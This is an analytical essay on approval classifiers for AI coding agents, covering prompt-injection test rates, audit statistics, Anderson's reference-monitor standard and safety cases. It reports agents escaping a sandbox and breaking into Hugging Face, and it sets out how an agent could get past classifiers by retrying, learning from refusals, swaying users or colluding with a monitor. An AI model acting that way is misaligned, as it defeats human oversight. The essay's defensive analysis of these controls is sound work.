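The Opus 5 system card gives an example of this clustering. In one test of computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, a difference the overall rate doesn't show.

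Ten attempts may also be too few to expose a weakness. In a similar coding test, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios. In a scenario with the average success rate of those 13, ten attempts would expose the weakness only about one time in six. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, so it was probably more effective than an attacker new to them would be. With Anthropic's injection scan on, it still succeeded in 4 of the 40 scenarios.

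### Attackers who change their approach

In the same system card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security". A model may resist every attack on a list and still fail against a new one. An interval doesn't account for this, because it applies only to further attacks drawn from the same source.

A fixed set of attacks can become outdated quickly, as results from one benchmark suggest. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, maintains a benchmark of attacks that worked on several models. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports 4.8% for Opus 5. The later figure covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Some requests in the later test also went to an older model, so the new attacks may not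 explain the whole increase.

Gray Swan's competitions also let us compare attacks aimed at a model with attacks aimed at other models. Models that contestants targeted usually do worse on the benchmark, because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic leaves those models out to keep the comparison fair, which is sensible for ranking models. But the published rates then measure how well a model resists attacks made for other models, whereas someone trying to get past Claude Code would presumably practise on Claude Code itself.

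In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, says that a researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode in August 2026. The 0 of 720 result covered only the attacks that Trajectory Labs had, so this report doesn't contradict it. Earlier that month, Willison had asked for more independent confirmation of the Trajectory Labs result.

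Adaptive tests can also exaggerate the danger. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and each failed attempt gives a defender another chance to notice the attack. At a success rate of 0.56%, an attacker would need about 180 attempts for each success, and a monitor would only have to catch a few of the failures to alert an auditor in time. But if the agent ignores the planted text, an approval classifier has no dangerous action to flag, so those early warnings would have to come from the injection scan.

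The number of targets matters too. An attacker can send the same email to 1,000 inboxes. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, one agent on average will obey it, and no single user will have received a suspicious number of attempts.

### The misses that nobody checks

A company could try to avoid the problems of artificial tests by measuring its classifier on real work. If its auditors examined the blocked actions and recorded which were dangerous, the company would learn the classifier's precision but not its miss rate.

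Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 calls and blocks 48, and auditors review only the blocked calls and find that 8 were dangerous. The classifier missed 20% of the dangerous calls if 2 of the 9,952 allowed calls were dangerous, and 90% if 72 were. The audit records would be identical in both cases. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give a definitive examination only to patients whose first test was positive, which makes the first test look more sensitive than it is.

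Finding some misses by other means helps only a little in estimating the miss rate if people find mainly the obvious ones. Somebody had noticed each of the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's set. If the classifier is worse at recognising the kinds nobody notices, its true miss rate is above 17%. The interval of 9% to 30% doesn't allow for this bias, and a larger set collected the same way would have it too.

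Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode in real sessions has a similar gap, because for both modes it counts only the harm that the company's safety pipeline flagged.

A very low reported rate of misbehaviour can depend on what the monitor noticed. Anthropic detected Opus 5 trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. If the monitoring missed half of such attempts, the true rate would be twice the detected rate.

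### What random audits can rule out

The direct remedy is to audit a random sample of allowed calls. If auditors find nothing dangerous in *n* random calls, then by the same rule for a result of zero, the dangerous share is probably below 3/*n*. Ruling out a share of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 audits.

The table below shows what this would mean for a classifier that blocks 8 dangerous calls in every 10,000, assuming auditors recognise every dangerous call they examine.

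| Random audits with nothing found | Dangerous share of allowed calls | Miss rate | Time needed at 20 audits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 93% | 15 working days |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 56% | 150 working days |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 11% | 1,500 working days, or about six years |

After 300 clean audits, a team would know almost nothing about the miss rate. Auditors who recognised only half of the dangerous calls would need 60,000 audits to support the same claim as 30,000 perfect audits.

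Six years of random audits, 30,000 in all, would probably find some misses. If the classifier's true miss rate for dangerous calls were 17%, and 10 calls in 10,000 were dangerous, the audits would find about five. The 95% interval for the miss rate would then run from about 6% to 32%, no narrower than the one from Anthropic's 52 cases. The advantage is that these misses would come from ordinary work, including kinds that no employee had noticed.

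Sampling some groups of calls more heavily can save a lot of work. At Anthropic's rates, about 60% of the missed calls would be among the 8% of all calls that the quick check flagged and the slower check cleared. Finding five misses in that group would take roughly 3,900 audits. The team would still have to sample the other calls at a lower rate and give each of those audits more weight in the total. Skipping them entirely would bring back verification bias, because only calls flagged by the quick check would be audited.

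Reading whole sessions would be faster than reading isolated calls, but 300 sessions of 100 calls each provide less evidence than 30,000 independent audits. An agent that misunderstands a request may take many dangerous actions in one session and none in the next fifty. As in the test with 14 scenarios, the number of separate situations matters more than the number of calls.

### Testing with planted cases

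If a company plants dangerous actions itself, it knows which ones the classifier should catch, so it can calculate the miss rate directly, without a human audit. With 300 varied cases, it could measure a miss rate of about 17% to within roughly 4 percentage points. People still have to write realistic cases and check that each one is something the user didn't authorise.

Apollo's pilot and Anthropic's study of paid testers both worked this way. Planted cases can also test the whole process, from the classifier's verdict to the auditor's decision, but each case the classifier flags then uses up an audit.

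Even a few planted cases can reveal that a monitor's alerts aren't reaching anyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging for about 50,000 contractors, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Reviewers couldn't tell from the lack of alerts whether the system was broken or no contractor had asked for anything dangerous. Sending a known dangerous request through one of those accounts each week and checking that an alert arrived would probably have revealed the fault within days.

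Planted cases can't establish the base rate of dangerous actions. A company that knows its classifier misses 7% of planted attacks still doesn't know whether real agents attempt one dangerous action a day or a hundred. It can roughly estimate this from the real ones it catches. If the classifier catches 93 in a month and misses 7% of all real dangerous actions, there were probably about 100. But this works only if real dangerous actions are as easy to catch as planted attacks.

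Planted attacks could be easier or harder to catch than real mistakes. An inserted action lacks the steps that would normally lead up to it, so it may look out of place and be easier to catch. But Apollo designed its attacks to find where the classifier fails, which should make them harder to catch than most real mistakes. Planted cases also become less useful once developers have tuned a classifier against them. Its score on those cases then partly reflects the developers' knowledge of the answers, so Apollo needed a second set.

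Testers also can't plant a kind of danger they haven't thought of. Random audits can find one, but only if it is fairly common. A team that used two of its 20 daily audits to check random calls would check about 500 in a year. If it found no danger in them, it could rule out an unforeseen danger that occurred in more than about 0.6% of allowed calls, or 1.2% if its auditors recognise only half of the dangerous calls they review.

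## Would an approval classifier hold if the agent worked against it?

A security monitor has to account for agents that deliberately try to get past it, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its classifier would stop one. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, which are two of the four causes of danger it lists, and OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not protect against scheming.

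In March 2026, Anthropic wrote "We don't currently see this in practice" about its fourth cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own, and added that it checks every model for this before release. Over the next few months, the big AI companies disclosed unauthorised actions by their own agents. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete a task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also reached real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network isolation, the Chinese technology site ITHome reports.

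These disclosures don't directly contradict Anthropic's statement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to finish a task, so in Anthropic's terms they were overeager, though to an extreme degree. But the disclosures also show that an agent can work hard against a safeguard without any secret goal, if it is capable and keeps looking for a version of its action that the safeguard will allow. Trębacz and colleagues expected this pressure on a smaller scale, and OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game Auto-review. A hidden goal would make the problem worse, mainly because the agent would also have a reason to wait for a good opportunity and to hide what it had done.

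### A standard from 1972

Computer security has a standard for safeguards that must withstand an opponent. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. An expert panel concluded in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that no commercial system could do this safely. Their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental, so the systems' controls guarded only against accidents and errors. The panel was worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. A coding agent has the same kind of access.

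Anderson proposed building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It compares each attempt with a table of permissions. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, and each cell lists the operations allowed. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

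- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it every time.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson counts any program that a system exempts from the check as part of the security mechanism, so those programs must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system to show how a real product fails. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, for anyone to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

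In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for security. Two of them, simplicity and checking every access, overlap with Anderson's requirements. Others are that a system should forbid anything not expressly permitted, stay secure even if its design is public, and give each program only the access it needs. Another is that sensitive operations should require two parties. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of launching a missile.

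### How the two products compare with the standard

| Requirement | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every action | No. Safe tools, most edits inside the project and commands under narrow user rules skip the classifier | No. The reviewer checks requests to leave the sandbox, and the operating system limits the rest |
| Resists tampering | Partly. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and guards its own settings, but users can add exceptions | Partly. The operating system enforces the sandbox, but the reviewer reads text that the agent wrote or fetched |
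| Is simple enough to verify | No. A language model decides | No. A language model decides |
| Forbids by default | Partly. A call without a verdict doesn't run, but a call that matches no block rule usually does | Mostly. The sandbox forbids what it doesn't permit, and a request without a verdict doesn't run |
| Doesn't depend on secrecy | Partly. Users can print the default rules, but the model is closed | Mostly. The code and default policy are public, but the model is closed |
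| Takes two parties | No. Either of the two checks can allow a call | Sometimes. A denied action needs both the user and the reviewer before it can run |
| Grants only necessary access | Only if the user adds a sandbox or narrower permissions | Mostly, if the sandbox is narrow |

Neither product comes close to being a reference monitor, although Codex does better because its sandbox supplies some of what the reviewer lacks.

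Anderson's rule on exemptions would make Claude Code's file editor and every command under a user's standing rule part of the security mechanism, so somebody would have to verify them to the same standard as the rest of it. Nobody does this for a project's test scripts. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but Anthropic calls its list of these a best effort and says any such list will be incomplete. Codex users can create the same problem with broad command rules, which OpenAI warns "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

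Even much smaller classifiers would be hard to verify. Anderson wanted a proof that the design was secure and then a demonstration that the finished system matched the design. A reference monitor compares a request with a table, so the correct verdict is exactly defined. Auto mode's classifier has to decide whether "clean up old branches" covers a particular deletion, and a proof would need an exact definition of the right answer, which doesn't exist.

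Testing doesn't fill this gap. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", the red teams of his day, because their results depended heavily on who was in them. Fixing the flaws they found gave no assurance that none were left. If a team found nothing, the most anyone could say was that the system's security was unknown, though every team he knew of had found something. The 720 attacks that failed against auto mode likewise leave its security unknown.

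Forbidding by default helps against dangers that nobody has foreseen. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares it to a shop's emergency exit, which nobody can use to get in. Codex's sandbox forbids by default, so even an unforeseen kind of network request needs approval. Auto mode's classifier works mainly from a list of things to block. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, which should catch some dangers that no rule mentions, but it can't forbid every unlisted command without stopping ordinary work.

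Publishing a classifier's rules is riskier than publishing an encryption method, whose security depends on a key that its owner can keep secret and replace. A classifier has no key, so people who know the rules and can use the same model can practise against it. Many companies also use the same classifier, so a weakness found at one probably exists at the others. Still, publication lets customers check what the rules forbid and lets outsiders report mistakes, and rules shipped to so many users would be hard to keep secret anyway.

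Saltzer and Schroeder also counted ease of use as a security principle, because people avoid protection that gets in their way. The approval classifiers meet this principle very well. Even a safeguard that meets every other requirement does nothing in a session where the user has disabled it, and many Claude Code users were skipping permission checks before auto mode became the default.

### What a perfect reference monitor would still allow

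Suppose the server holding the "old branches" had a perfect reference monitor. The user has permission to delete any branch on the server, so the agent acting for her does too. The monitor would check the deletion against its table, find the permission and let the command run. The table would not record that she had meant only the branches on her own computer.

An approval classifier has a chance of stopping this deletion because it reads what she asked for. Trębacz and colleagues describe using a language model instead of fixed rules as giving up determinism for expressivity. The model can interpret an ambiguous request, but nobody can guarantee its answer, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same answer but covers only what somebody wrote into it.

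The advantage reverses when the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a colleague's job by mistake. A cluster normally records who owns each job. If it let users cancel only their own jobs, it would block the agent's command every time, however the agent had arrived at it. Auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the list of jobs, so it can't reliably identify the job's owner.

A company should use ordinary access rules for whatever it can state exactly, such as ownership, approved network destinations and protected branches, and leave the classifier to judge what the user meant. The classifier then has fewer ways to make a serious mistake, and an agent that gets past it is still bound by rules that no wording can change.

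Anderson's report suggests a more drastic option, which is to limit what the agent can do. The panel thought the computers of 1972 could safely serve users with different clearances if trustworthy people had built the system and users could only look things up in a database. Letting users program made the problem much harder. By the same reasoning, an agent with one tool that lists the user's jobs and another that cancels one of them would leave much less to judge than an agent with a command line. It would also be much less useful, because people mostly use coding agents for programming.

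### What an agent can learn from a block

Telling a cooperative agent that an action was blocked works well, because the agent can look for a safer way to continue. But an agent trying to get past the classifier would learn something from every refusal about which actions the classifier blocks.

Claude Code usually returns only a rule name, which reveals less than the reasons Codex gives. Codex also reports timeouts separately from denials, with a note that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The instruction not to work around a block restrains only an agent inclined to follow it.

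A monitor that silently flags an action for an auditor gives the agent no feedback, but it doesn't stop the action either. When an action has to be blocked in advance, a company could send the agent a very short message and save the full explanation for the auditor. Honest agents would then recover from mistaken blocks less often, because they would know less about what to change.

An auditor may learn more from the agent's next step after a block than from the blocked action. An agent that made an honest mistake should drop the idea or ask the user. An agent that tries to reach the same outcome another way has either ignored an explicit instruction or misunderstood it, and both are worth an audit. An auditor can't distinguish these cases from a single verdict, but often could from a record of the whole session.

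### Repeated tries

Published miss rates describe one attempt at a time, and an agent can usually try again. If the classifier misses a share *m* of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it allows at least one of *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Both products interrupt the agent after three consecutive blocks. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on overeager actions, the agent would have a 43% chance of getting at least one of three attempts through before that limit stops it.

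| Miss rate for one try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (real overeager actions, auto mode) | 43% | 84% | 98% |
| 7% (Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, auto mode) | 20% | 52% | 77% |
| 1% (hypothetical) | 3% | 10% | 18% |

Real tries are correlated, which can push the figure in either direction. Repeating an identical call achieves little, because auto mode gave the same answer at least 95% of the time when Sharma and colleagues reran it on the same calls. If the classifier always missed the same 17% of dangerous actions and always caught the rest, a hundred repetitions would leave the chance of success at 17%. In an intermediate case, it would always miss 12% of dangerous actions and miss the others at random about 6% of the time. The average miss rate would still be about 17%, but three tries would have roughly a 26% chance of success.

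But an agent that used each of the classifier's refusals to choose its next attempt might do better than 43%. Nobody has published a test of a coding agent that adapts this way, so 43% is not an upper or lower bound on how well one would do.

Repeated tries look much less dangerous if someone reads the alarms. In the independent case, 17% of agents succeed on the first try, without being blocked. Another 26% succeed after one or two blocks, so about 60% of the agents that succeed within three tries would already have set off an alarm. The classifier would have failed to stop them, but an auditor who looked at the session soon enough could still limit the damage.

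Single blocks are too common to identify these sessions. Several different attempts at the same outcome should be rarer, so a company could audit those first. It would have to count the attempts itself, preferably across sessions, because auto mode's limits apply within a session and Codex's within a single turn. Neither would connect attempts made in different sessions.

### Whose permission counts?

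Suppose an employee tells the agent to send a customer list to her private email address so that she can work on it at home. Her instruction names the data and the destination, so what she wants is clear, but her employer would forbid sending the list there.

Saltzer and Schroeder call a control discretionary if the creator of a file or other object can change that control. Military secrecy rules are nondiscretionary, so a general can't give a secret document he wrote to an uncleared friend. Anderson's monitor had to enforce rules of that kind against the user. An approval classifier mostly works on the user's behalf and treats her clear consent as a reason to allow an action.

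Hard denies address part of the problem. Anthropic lets organisations add their own, which still apply when an employee asks for an exception. In Codex, a company can write its own section of the reviewer's policy, and that section overrides anything an individual user writes.

A hard deny is still an instruction to a language model, so the classifier can misjudge whether an action falls under it. A user can also avoid it by leaving auto mode. To restrict both the user and the agent, the employer needs a safeguard that neither controls, such as a network rule that blocks uploads to unapproved destinations.

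A user's consent also matters when the user means no harm. Auto mode's classifier already tends to read too much into what users say, and an agent working against it could ask for permission in terms that a busy person would accept. The log would then show an authorised action. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that makes people judge whether access is necessary before they get it. A permission prompt works as a prescript only if the user actually makes that judgment, so an auditor investigating harm from an approved action should find out what the user thought they were agreeing to.

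### Is the classifier's own model trustworthy?

So far we have assumed that the classifier can make mistakes but does not intentionally undermine oversight. Because it is also a language model, the fourth cause on Anthropic's list could in principle apply to it too.

A weaker or older model is the cautious choice of classifier, and people have had longer to study an older one. But stronger models judged risk and users' intentions better in OpenAI's tests, so choosing a more trustworthy model probably lets more ordinary mistakes through. Those mistakes currently seem far more common than sabotage.

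Critics of OpenAI's after-the-fact monitoring object that OpenAI uses one of its newest models to watch agents built on similar models. If the agent were scheming, the monitor might be scheming too and not report it. OpenAI replies that it checks each session several times with different monitors, including some older models. It also argues that the misbehaviour it sees comes mostly from too much focus on completing the task, and that its strongest models are currently the best choice for catching this. A monitor is not trying to complete the agent's task, so it has little reason to misbehave in the same way.

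That is a good answer to the problems OpenAI has found so far, but it is weaker against a fault that both models picked up in training. Using an older or smaller model reduces the risk of a shared fault but doesn't remove it, because developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which could pass the fault on.

Using several monitors also helps less if they make the same mistakes. Based on Apollo Research's tests, about 6% of attacks got past both the old and new versions of auto mode's classifier, compared with the roughly 1% expected if their errors were independent. Monitors built on different models might share fewer mistakes than two versions of one classifier, but no company seems to have published the overlap for such monitors.

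Auto mode gives a disloyal classifier little room for elaborate planning, since the quick check writes out no reasoning and the agent can communicate with it only through commands. Codex's reviewer has more freedom, but either one could help a dangerous agent just by approving a single action.

A company could look for this kind of bias by planting the same dangerous actions in sessions from several model families. If a classifier was more lenient towards agents from its own family, it would miss more of the actions planted in their sessions. Similar miss rates across families would be less reassuring if the classifier could recognise the test. OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, and a company would need the same check for its monitors.

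This question will probably become more pressing. OpenAI wrote in August that it expects models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

### Other layers

Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly reply that no single safeguard has to stop a determined agent. OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth. If one layer fails, another may prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can step in. If a classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and a sandbox contained nine in ten of those, only 1.7% of all dangerous actions would do their full damage.

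As with repeated tries, that multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, but an agent that understood both safeguards would look for actions that both allow. Combining safeguards is more useful when they work in different ways. Two language models that read the same transcript can both wrongly approve the same plausible request, whereas a network rule doesn't depend on how plausible the request is.

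In the July incident, the agents escaped a sandbox, which enforces fixed limits through the operating system. The sandbox was the layer closest to Anderson's standard, so its failure is a good argument for having several layers. The escape probably wouldn't have surprised Anderson, because modern operating systems are vastly larger than GCOS III. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

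During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees or customers use a model for real work, the model needs access to real systems, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls within the product. Auto-review operates at this later stage, so it matters most when containment is loosest and a mistaken approval can do the most harm.

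Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded research monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. That system examines a model's internal activity at every word or word fragment the model produces, whereas an approval classifier runs only when the agent proposes certain actions.

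An alarm is also useful only if somebody can act on it. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models and doesn't rely on each job having an off switch. This is much closer to Anderson's idea of a mechanism that nobody can skip, because a model can't produce another command without that infrastructure. The decision to give the order still depends on monitors and people.

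Anderson would have had a more basic objection to all these layers, because the panel believed that security had to be part of a system's design from the start. If developers keep adding controls to an existing system, nobody can tell whether the controls cover everything or when the system has become secure. A company that relies on many imperfect layers therefore needs a way to argue that together they are enough.

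### Safety cases

Such an argument is usually called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used them. The developer makes a specific claim, such as that no single fault will disable an aircraft's brakes, and backs each part of it with evidence that others can examine.

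On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

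The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several recommendations from the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The guidelines say developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and any service a model could reach during training. Developers should also run live, high-recall monitoring connected to a system that calls a person and automatically pauses the run before it does harm, and store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

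The recommendation on transcripts applies Anderson's first requirement, tamper-proofing, to the log instead of the classifier's decision. A log is much easier to make tamper-proof than a language model's judgement, and the log would still be reliable if the agent had fooled the classifier. But the recommendation on recall conflicts with how companies tune approval classifiers, because they give up some recall to spare users false alarms.

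These guidelines apply only to training, so they don't require a safety case for Auto-review or any other safeguard in a released product. A safety case for an approval classifier would have to account for every kind of action that skips it and include results from tests against attackers who were allowed to adapt. A narrow claim, such as that the agent can't switch off logging, would be easier to defend because a company could enforce it with ordinary access rules and then test it. Nobody has the evidence needed to support the broader claim that the classifier stops dangerous actions.

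It also matters who judges the argument. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions about whether the safeguards are sufficient, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability. The Greek trade publication InfoCom reports that the criteria for the first such level would focus on how well people can monitor the models. The proposal left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments might play.
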